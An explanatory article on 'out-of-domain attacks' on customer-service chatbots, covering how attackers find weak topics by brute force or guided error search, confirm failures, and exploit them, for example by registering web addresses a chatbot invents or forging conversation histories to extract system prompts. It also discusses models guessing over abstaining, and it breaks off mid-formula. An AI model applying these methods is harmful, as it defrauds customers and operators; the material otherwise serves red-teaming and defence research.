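# Out-of-domain attacks on chatbots: how weak topics are found and exploited

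## What an out-of-domain attack is

In an out-of-domain attack, an attacker systematically searches for topics that a chatbot handles poorly, then exploits its behaviour on those topics. In the original example, a customer service chatbot books flights well but handles car rentals badly. Criminals discover this weakness and use it to trick customers who want to rent a car into giving up personal information. *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants* (Ye and Li, 2020) introduced both the name and the example in a survey of the ways an attacker could harm a chatbot or its users.

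In their survey, Ye and Li define a chatbot as any application designed to hold natural conversations with people, and divide it into four modules. The client module is the app, web page or smart speaker through which the customer types or talks. The communication module carries the messages. The response generation module interprets each message and produces a reply, and the database module stores message histories, user preferences and facts used in replies. Ye and Li place the out-of-domain attack in the response generation module. Encryption and login checks protect other parts of the system but do little against this attack, because the attacker's question arrives through the normal channel and looks like any other question.

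An out-of-domain attack targets the weak areas of a chatbot that performs very well in a few subject areas, or domains, but "lacks authoritative knowledge on other domains". An attacker can look for these weak areas by brute force, asking about one topic after another and noting where the answers fail. The attacker can also use a "probing neural network", a second model that estimates the chatbot's confidence in its reply, to find likely failures. Ye and Li expect a successful attack to cause major damage because the chatbot's behaviour in these areas "may be highly unpredictable".

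The account is three short paragraphs, one of which covers defences, chiefly a detector for out-of-domain requests. Ye and Li report no experiment, and they did not build a probing network, count queries or document a victim. They also do not explain how the criminal in the car-rental story gets between the customer and the chatbot, a necessary step because only the customer receives the bad answer.

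### Two kinds of chatbot

When Ye and Li wrote, the common tools for building customer service chatbots started from a fixed list of intents, which are actions a customer may want, such as moving money between accounts. The developer collects example requests for each intent, trains a classifier to sort new requests among the intents, and attaches a response to each. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test set on this pattern, with 150 intents in ten subject areas, plus 1,200 requests that match none of them. In their example, a personal finance chatbot correctly answers a question about an account balance, then mistakes an unsupported request for a supported one and gives an unrelated answer. In a third exchange, it recognises that it cannot help and says so. Larson and colleagues consider unsupported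 requests inevitable, since most users do not know exactly what a system can do.

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have trained on a very wide range of text. The operator, the company that deploys the chatbot, adapts the model to its business with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The operator usually supplies documents as well, and software adds the passages that match a customer's question to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). Many operators also connect tools, such as an order lookup or a web search. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots of this kind to websites and found them on 17,474 sites in April 2025.

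Replacing intent classifiers with language models can make failures harder to notice. An intent classifier that misreads a question about car rentals may reply with flight times, and the customer notices the mistake. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about car rentals even if it hasn't been given the facts.

### Coverage and scope

What can go wrong on a topic depends on the chatbot's coverage of it and on whether it falls within the chatbot's scope. Coverage is how well the chatbot's training data, documents and tools equip it to answer. Scope is the set of requests that the operator wants it to answer. The two nearly coincide in a chatbot built on intents, because a request that matches no intent is both unsupported and unwanted. They differ more in a chatbot built on a general-purpose model.

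| | Inside the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Good coverage** | The baggage allowance on a standard fare, which the airline's documents state | Today's weather at the destination, which a search tool can find but the airline has told the chatbot not to discuss |
| **Thin coverage** | Whether a cello may travel in the cabin on a partner airline's flight, which no document mentions | The deposit and insurance terms of a car-rental firm at the airport |

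A weak topic is one with thin coverage on which the chatbot's error rate is high. It can be inside or outside the scope, so it can fall in either cell of the bottom row. Ye and Li's question about car rentals is out of scope (right column) as long as the airline sells only flights. If the airline starts to offer rental cars as an extra, the same question comes into scope (left column), but the chatbot is no better at answering it.

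The weather example comes from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The model should follow the airline's instruction without being told the reason, which is probably to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays. Operators may also restrict the model to their core use case. If the system prompt neither covers nor excludes a task, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to lean towards helping. For example, a software company's support chatbot should typically answer a general coding question. A chatbot will therefore tend to have a wide scope if its operator doesn't specify one.

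Kaya and colleagues obtained the system prompts of 219 live chatbots, all from sites using one plugin, and 97% of the prompts told the chatbot to reject requests outside its intended scope. But 76% of the prompts were minor variations on ready-made templates, so the limits often reflect the template more than the business. One such instruction tells the chatbot that if the answer is "not included in the info", it should say it is not sure. This treats a question as out of scope whenever the chatbot's information doesn't cover it.

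Researchers also mix the two properties, and "out-of-domain request" means different things in different studies. Larson and colleagues use the term "out-of-scope" for a request that matches no supported intent. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) defines an out-of-domain request purely by the operator's policy. In one of its examples, a user asks a chatbot for booking medical appointments to rewrite a mixed number as a fraction. The model answers correctly, but this counts as a failure because the chatbot should have refused. *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* (Qammar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adopts the four modules and lists out-of-domain attacks among the threats, but describes them as involving irrelevant information from outside the chatbot's domain. It leaves out the search for weak topics, which was the core of Ye and Li's idea.

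These differences affect which defences work. An operator can repair thin coverage by adding documents, or limit the harm through abstention, where the chatbot declines to answer or hands the request to a person instead of guessing. Neither remedy stops a chatbot meant for booking appointments from correctly answering questions about fractions. Preventing that requires a rule about scope that the model reliably follows.

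### Confidence and access

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. The estimate may come from the model itself or from something that observes the model. Confidence is useful to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of correct answers. For example, about 80% of replies with a stated confidence of 80% should be correct.

To find weak topics, an attacker only needs to rank requests by how likely the chatbot is to fail on them, even if the estimated probabilities are wrong. The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a wrong answer) above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

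Ye and Li's probing network estimates the chatbot's own confidence. A network that only reproduced that confidence would miss the errors a chatbot makes confidently, which are probably the most useful to a criminal because the customer sees no sign in the reply that it is wrong. A probe network in a stricter sense is more useful. It is a second model, trained to predict whether the chatbot will answer a given request correctly.

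How well someone can build an out-of-domain attack depends on their access to the system. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's replies, while one with white-box access also sees the model's weights and internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. A visitor to an airline's website normally has black-box access. If the airline uses a model whose weights are public, the attacker can download a copy and study its weights and activations, but the copy won't include the airline's documents and tools.

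Poor engineering can also expose a chatbot's system prompt. Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied accepted a conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it was genuine. By forging that history on sites that used these plugins, the researchers extracted system prompts from 219 of 300 chatbots, while asking for the prompt directly worked in 1% of cases. Someone who has read the system prompt knows the chatbot's stated scope without sending queries to test it.

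### The four steps of the attack

Ye and Li describe searching for weak topics and exploiting them. For an attack to work, the attacker must also choose where to look and check that the failure is real, which makes four steps.

1. The attacker chooses candidate topics. Good candidates lie close to the chatbot's business, because customers have to raise them of their own accord. For an airline they might include car rental, travel insurance and visas.
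2. The attacker tests the topics or predicts which ones will fail. Testing means sending requests and checking the replies, so the attacker must know the right answers or have a cheap way to look them up. Prediction means ranking the topics with a probe network and spending queries only on the most promising.
3. The attacker confirms the failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one wrong reply may be a fluke. Kaya and colleagues ran each of their own attacks ten times per setting, and a number of them worked in some runs and failed in others. A criminal who depends on customers meeting the same error has to repeat and reword the question.
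4. The attacker exploits the failure, at the expense of the customer, the operator or a third party.

In Ye and Li's story, the victim is the customer. The operator can also be the victim when an attacker takes the customer's role and, without an intermediary, gets the chatbot to offer a promise or price the company never approved. A third party can be harmed too, for example if the chatbot sends people to a fraudster posing as a genuine rental firm.

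The missing step in the car-rental story belongs to the fourth stage. Ye and Li's survey describes two methods that could fill it, although they don't connect either to out-of-domain attacks. One is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which software intercepts and replaces messages. A program called Honeybot, for example, steers a conversation between two people towards a subject such as favourite films, where malicious links look natural, and then inserts them. The other is a malicious skill, a third-party app for a voice assistant. A fake ticket-reservation skill could pretend to hand the user over to a different skill and keep collecting information. In a study cited in the survey, almost half of 156 users tried to switch skills in the middle of an interaction.

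Both routes would work, but neither really depends on a weak topic. A criminal who can already rewrite the chatbot's messages can insert a fake rental offer however good the chatbot is at car rentals. The weakness matters more if the chatbot's own error leads the customer to the criminal. A model may invent a web address, software package, phone number or policy and present it as real. An attacker who registers the invented address or package can then wait for victims there without intercepting any messages, and there are documented cases of this.

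### Neighbouring attacks

Several better-known attacks also work by sending a chatbot chosen text. The closest to an out-of-domain attack is the "reverse dialogue generator" in *Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It starts from a sentence the attacker wants the chatbot to say and looks for an input that produces it. Ye and Li discuss it separately, under adversarial text samples.

Liu and colleagues tried to make a chatbot produce chosen target sentences, with only black-box access to it. The chatbot had been trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They fed it 160,000 Twitter posts, recorded its replies, and trained a second network to predict the post from the reply. They then improved that network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inputs that made the chatbot's answer similar in meaning to the target, on a scale where 1 is a match. For each target, the best version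 tried up to 200 inputs and kept the most successful. When the targets had four or more words and the chatbot had produced them before, similarity exceeded 0.7 in roughly 80% or more of cases. Sentences written by people were harder to elicit. For those of seven to ten words, the average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.57 when the chatbot received the post that had originally prompted the sentence.

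The paper rules out brute force because nobody can query another company's chatbot without limit. Its method needed at least 160,000 queries before the reinforcement learning began, so it saves queries only afterwards, when one trained network is used for many targets. The larger difference from an out-of-domain attack is the goal. Liu and colleagues need one particular output, whatever the topic, while an out-of-domain attacker needs a topic on which the chatbot is unreliable and may be able to use many different wrong answers.

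A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the safeguards set by the model's developer, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. Kaya and colleagues describe it as a contest between the developer and the user. An out-of-domain attack need not involve those safeguards, since no developer forbids a question about car rentals.

In prompt injection, the developer and the operator are trusted, and an untrusted user, or whoever wrote a document that the chatbot reads, plants instructions that override the operator's. This is harder to separate from an out-of-domain attack. Kaya and colleagues, for example, used prompt injection to make a simulated sales chatbot for water bottles write computer code, which was outside its scope but is a task that the model does well. However, an attacker can find a topic with thin coverage by asking an ordinary question, without planting any instructions.

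The main American reference work on attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has no entry for out-of-domain attacks, though it indexes prompt injection, data poisoning and many others. The work, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also excludes flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an adversary. Out-of-domain attacks are hard to classify under that exclusion because the flaw is ordinary inaccuracy, but an adversary deliberately looks for it.

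## Why chatbots behave unpredictably on topics they cover poorly

Out-of-domain attacks exploit inaccuracy that has different causes in the two kinds of chatbot. An intent classifier has to choose from a fixed list of intents even when none fits. A language model can reply with anything, including "I don't know", but its training often makes a guess more likely.

### Forced choices in intent classifiers

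An intent classifier computes a score for each intent on its list, then turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax function. If there are K intents with scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of intent i is

P(i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose an airline's chatbot has only three intents, and a customer types "rent me a car". Renting resembles booking, so the classifier might produce these scores:

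| Intent | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Cancel a flight | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Ask about baggage | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The chatbot treats the request as a flight booking with about 94% confidence. The probabilities of the three known intents must sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". The formula also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages, even if such low scores meant that all three intents fitted badly. The 94% therefore means only that "book a flight" fits better than the other two intents, and it may still fit poorly. A rule that rejected every request below 90% confidence would accept this one.

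More examples of flight bookings would not solve the problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. One score almost always rises faster than the others there, so its lead grows without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. In the airline example, doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 99.7%, and tripling them raises it to 99.99%.

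The proof applies to almost any setting of the network's weights. Extra in-domain data can change which intent scores highest and how fast its score grows, but it doesn't stop the growth. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the effect completely.

Their theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, which limits its relevance to chatbots. Pixel values are bounded, and the numbers that represent a sentence usually are too. But the researchers also found overconfidence on normal images. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those kinds.

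Extra training that penalised confidence on random noise reduced the 80% to 26%, but it worked much less well on images that resembled the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 82% on handwritten letters before the extra training and 75% after it. A question about car rentals resembles a flight-booking chatbot's training data roughly as a handwritten letter resembles a digit, so the topics most useful to an attacker may also be the hardest to correct. Some detectors of out-of-domain requests instead measure how far a request is from the training examples.

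### Rare facts in language models

A language model has no list of intents to choose from, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors still follow from how developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. It can spell words that were rare in that text because spelling follows patterns, but arbitrary facts don't follow patterns. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, and the exact deposit at one car-rental desk is hard to infer from the deposits at others.

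The researchers estimate the resulting error rate from the facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing: when many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. In a simplified setting where every fact is random, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

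error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures poor calibration. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19%.

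A model can avoid the bound if δ is large, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything, so these errors are not inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise abstained would make none.

A chatbot can also be weak on a topic because it handles the task badly, even when it has all the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, was asked ten times to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" and gave answers of "2" or "3", when the correct answer is 1. The same company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, works through the word letter by letter and reliably gets it right.

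### Why models guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from abstaining at this stage. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p. Even guessing a random birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, scores higher on average than abstaining.

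Deducting points for errors changes the calculation. With a deduction of k points, the expected score of a guess becomes p − k(1 − p), and "I don't know" still scores zero:

| Chance that the guess is right | No deduction | 1 point deducted | 3 points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Guessing then pays only if the probability of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 50% requires a deduction of 1 point, and one of 75% requires 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

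In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. This doesn't show how strongly the tests have shaped any particular model. OpenAI's GPT-4 provides some evidence that later training can damage calibration. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

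### How often current models guess

Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall in fields such as business, law and health. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and deducts nothing for abstaining. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs it, reported that even the best models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

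The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

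Other leading models still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrong and abstains or gives only a partial answer on the other 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the net score. Conversely, the very small model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of only 8%.

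Two chatbots with equal coverage of a topic can be very different targets, because one may abstain where the other gives a false answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, the older models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama abstained more, so it gave false descriptions for 30%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. But a chatbot can also abstain too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which few operators would accept from a customer service chatbot.

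### When fine-tuning makes things worse

An operator may try to fix poor coverage of a topic by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on the company's own material. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each factual question many times and counted a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

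The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes on facts it could recall before. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained it only on unknown facts. The model answered 95.6% of questions about the best-known facts correctly when training stopped at the point of best overall performance, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Stopping early avoided most of the damage, largely because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

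*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found the same pattern. Accuracy on known facts absent from the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts. An airline that fine-tunes its chatbot on a long list of rental terms could therefore create weak topics among questions the chatbot used to answer well.

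*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in the unfamiliar examples it was fine-tuned on. Developers can therefore pair some unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" during fine-tuning, which encourages the model to give the same reply to other unfamiliar questions.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

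Ye and Li warned that a chatbot may behave highly unpredictably on topics it covers poorly. This could mean that its answers vary between attempts, change with the wording of the question, or are stable but wrong.

If the training data give little reason to prefer one answer, the randomness in a model's choice of words can produce different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

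Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested how changes in wording affected dialogue models that predate the current generation of chatbots. They trained the models on technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system and scored how well the replies matched those of human helpers. Scores on this measure were generally low because many different replies can be suitable. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered one model's score for technical actions from 5.94 to 4.25, although the right reply was still the same. Negating the main verb should have changed the reply, but the score barely moved, to 6.06.

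Newer models handle paraphrases far better, but wording still matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked language models about concepts that don't exist. The models wrongly treated a concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. A customer who asks "what does the partner rental discount cover?" assumes there is a discount, and may be more likely to get an invented answer than one who asks whether it exists.

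*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats. It compared the model's most likely answer to each question with 15 randomly sampled ones, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models are now old, so the result doesn't show how common self-consistent errors are in the best current ones.

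Stable errors are the most useful to a criminal who needs other people to receive them. Suppose 500 customers ask an airline's chatbot for the web address of its rental partner. If the chatbot gives a particular false address 2% of the time, about ten customers see it. If it gives that address every time, a criminal who registers the address can reach all 500. Stable errors are also easier to confirm, because asking the same question a few times reveals the pattern.

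Self-consistent errors, which a chatbot repeats when asked the same question again, are harder for the operator to notice than errors that vary. One common check samples several answers and treats disagreement as a warning sign. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues found that such a check had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Methods that predict errors from a model's internal activations lost less accuracy.

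The attacker still faces two difficulties. Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words, so an answer that is stable under repetition may change when a customer rewords the question. Stable errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. An attacker therefore has to test the model that the operator uses, and the weakness may disappear when the operator changes models.

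Varying answers better suit an attacker who poses as a customer to get an unauthorised price or promise, because that attacker needs the wrong answer only once and can keep asking until it appears.

### Gaps in deployed systems

A deployed chatbot also depends on the documents, tools and instructions its operator supplies. Stronger models and web search help with some gaps in these much more than with others.

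Retrieval software typically ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so some passage always comes first, even if none contains the answer. A question about the deposit on a rental car might retrieve a passage about deposits on group flight bookings. If the model misses the difference, it may give the flight deposit as the answer. The model may also ignore the passage and answer from its training data.

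Instructing a chatbot to abstain can help when evidence is missing. In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that such an instruction eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But both models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered from the evidence. The test was small and used models from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how large this trade-off is today.

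Web search can supply public facts that the operator's documents lack, such as a rental firm's published terms, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. Newer models have since replaced both, and the questions are deliberately difficult, so an ordinary customer service chatbot should do better. Search still cannot find a rule that was never written down, such as a partner airline's unwritten policy on cellos in the cabin.

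A chatbot may also lack a tool it needs. For example, it may find the general terms for renting a car but have no connection to the rental firm's reservation system, so it can't check whether a car is available or book one. If it guesses, it may invent a price or report a reservation that doesn't exist.

Models are getting better at using the tools they have. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on τ³-Banking, an Artificial Analysis test that simulates customer support at a financial technology company. The model has to search a large collection of documents and use tools to complete tasks in several steps. But even a stronger model can't use a reservation system that the operator hasn't connected it to. At most, it can recognise the limit and send the customer elsewhere.

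When a system prompt doesn't mention a topic, the chatbot's scope is unclear. If an airline's prompt doesn't mention car rentals, for example, the model has to infer whether the airline wants it to answer questions about them. Anthropic's guidance for Claude favours helping in such cases, as described above. A stronger model may make a more sensible inference, but two airlines with identical prompts may want opposite things, and the model can't tell which from the prompt or a web search. Search can increase the risk, because it lets the chatbot give plausible answers on many more subjects the operator never considered.

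## Finding weak topics by brute force and by guided search

An attacker outside the company can't see which documents, tools or instructions a chatbot lacks. The attacker has to infer the chatbot's weak topics from its replies, either by testing one topic after another or by using earlier failures to choose the next question.

### Plain enumeration

In a brute-force search, the attacker lists topics that customers might raise, asks several questions on each and scores the replies. A language model can write the list and the questions in minutes, so most of the effort goes into sending the questions and checking the replies.

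The number of topics needed depends on how common weak ones are. If a share p of all topics is weak, n topics picked at random will include no weak ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to d, the chance of missing every weak topic that the attacker will accept, gives

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 2% and d = 5%, n is 148.3, so the attacker must try about 149 topics.

| Share of topics that are weak | Topics needed for a 5% chance of missing them all | Topics needed for a 1% chance |
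|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |

The last row matters because many weak topics are useless to a criminal. If only one weak topic in ten both comes up in customers' questions and leads to an exploitable error, the share of useful topics is 0.2% instead of 2%, and the search takes ten times as long.

The formula also assumes that the attacker recognises every weak topic after testing it. Suppose a chatbot gets 40% of questions wrong on weak topics and 2% wrong on all others. Three questions on a weak topic have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of producing at least one error. To keep the chance of failure at 5%, the attacker now has to test about 190 topics, using 570 questions. On average, about three weak topics will show an error, but so will about 11 of the others, by chance. Ten more questions on each of these 14 topics would usually separate the weak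 topics from the others, bringing the total to about 710 questions.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) enumerated topics on a much larger scale. In *LLMpedia*, they had models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the contents against Wikipedia and other web sources. The models generated about 1.3 million articles for about $3,500. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checks confirmed only 74.7% of what GPT-5 mini wrote. Leading models score above 90% on popular knowledge tests, so a broad enumeration can expose gaps that a fixed list of questions misses.

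### Knowing that a reply is wrong

Sending questions is easy to automate, but an attacker who doesn't know the right answers learns little from the chatbot's replies. There are four main ways to check the replies.

| Check | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reply with a reference source | A public page gives the answer | The answer is only in internal documents, or nobody has written it down |
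| Ask the same question again | The model is guessing and its answers vary | The model repeats the same error |
| Ask a different model | The two models have different weaknesses | Both are wrong, or the second lacks the operator's documents |
| Look up a thing that the reply names | The thing doesn't exist | It exists but is the wrong one |

A reference source gives the strongest evidence, but automated comparison introduces errors. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote questions and answers using reference material such as Wikipedia articles, and human checkers found mistakes in about 5% of them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates replies that contradict a reference from those that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. The distinction matters because a short reference leaves out many true facts. Its automated judge could also be too literal.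 One model correctly described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line, but the judge gave the model no credit for the reference fact that the railway is a branch line.

Even a fairly accurate judge produces many false leads when wrong replies are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and the judge catches all 20 but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 49 correct replies, more than twice the number of real errors.

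Repeating the question takes only a few more queries but works badly on errors that a model repeats. Comparing its answers with a second model's can catch some of these, but models often fail on the same questions, and the comparison misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. When the answers differ, the attacker still has to work out which one is wrong. If an airline's chatbot and a general assistant give different baggage fees, the airline's chatbot is more likely to be right because it has the airline's documents.

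Looking up a chatbot's answer, when that is possible, is the easiest way for an attacker to check it. For example, if a chatbot recommends a web address that nobody has registered, the attacker knows the address is wrong without knowing the right one. This makes invented addresses attractive targets.

### Stochastic error ascent

Guided search uses the results of earlier questions to choose later ones. In an early example, *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, Yu and Sagae (2021) searched for prompts that made the chatbot BlenderBot give unsafe replies. Human judges rated 26% of its replies unsafe, compared with 9% without the search, although the prompts themselves were about equally safe in both cases. The method needs access to the model's internals (white-box access), so a visitor to an airline's website couldn't use it on the airline's chatbot.

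Stochastic error ascent, a method from 2025, searches a large collection of reference documents for facts that a model doesn't know. It needs only the model's answers.

1. The program picks a first batch of paragraphs at random.
2. A language model writes multiple-choice questions from each paragraph and rephrases them. The paragraph supplies the correct answer, which solves the problem of confirmation.
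3. The target model answers without seeing the paragraph. If its error rate on the questions exceeds a set threshold, the program marks the paragraph as a weak point.
4. The program retrieves paragraphs similar to the marked ones and uses them for the next batch.
5. It prunes branches of the search that no longer lead to many errors.
6. It repeats the cycle until it has used up a fixed budget.

For example, if an airline's chatbot failed on the car-rental surcharge for young drivers, the next batch of prompts might cover deposits, insurance and fees for crossing a border.

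The developers ran the method on 7.1 million Wikipedia documents and eight language models. It found 40.7 times as many errors as an earlier system, Automated Capability Discovery, and 26.7% more than AutoBencher. It also cost less per error than either.

The first comparison provides little evidence about the value of guided search, because Automated Capability Discovery wasn't designed to find as many errors as possible. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, asked one model to invent tasks for another and kept those that were interestingly different from earlier ones, whether or not the second model solved them. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about $0.10 each.

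AutoBencher, a closer alternative, proposes topics, tests a model on each and uses the scores to propose harder ones. But it also favours topics that separate strong models from weak ones or change their usual ranking. For factual questions, it only considers topics whose Wikipedia articles have at least 500,000 views. An attacker would want a similar filter, since customers have to raise the topic themselves.

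AutoBencher's own results isolate the effect of feedback better. On human-written history questions, the best model had an error rate of 10%. This rose to 26% when AutoBencher proposed topics without access to earlier scores, and to 44% with access. A full run cost about $15.

### Guided search on newer models

Those experiments used models that are now old. Several guided searches from 2026 tested newer models, though not the strongest ones available at the end of the year.

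*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined a broad search for new topics with a local search around known failures. The program starts from questions in existing tests, writes new ones and uses web search or code to establish the answers. Four of the more recent targets, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-oss-20b, got 36% to 47% of the questions wrong when the search started from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Each test case cost less than $0.10. The older Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 86%, compared with 67% with AutoDetect, an earlier automated method.

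These rates are for questions that the program selected and modified because they were likely to cause errors, so ordinary customers would see far fewer errors. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about ordinary use because it only allowed questions that a real user might ask. It tested assistants that answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. One model, the planner, chose what kind of reasoning to test, and another wrote the questions. A separate judge scored each answer against the transcript, with no information about what the planner was looking for.

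Guided search found about 14 failures per 200-question run (7.1% of answers), while random selection of what to test found about six (2.9%). The two methods did equally well in the first round, but guided search did better as results accumulated. It also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process), at 2.14 million per failure compared with 5.27 million for random selection.

Both *ProbeLLM* and *Evaluation-as-Search* balance productive areas against untested ones with a rule called an upper confidence bound. In the version that Khairy and colleagues used, each area gets the score

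failure rate so far + √(ln N / k)

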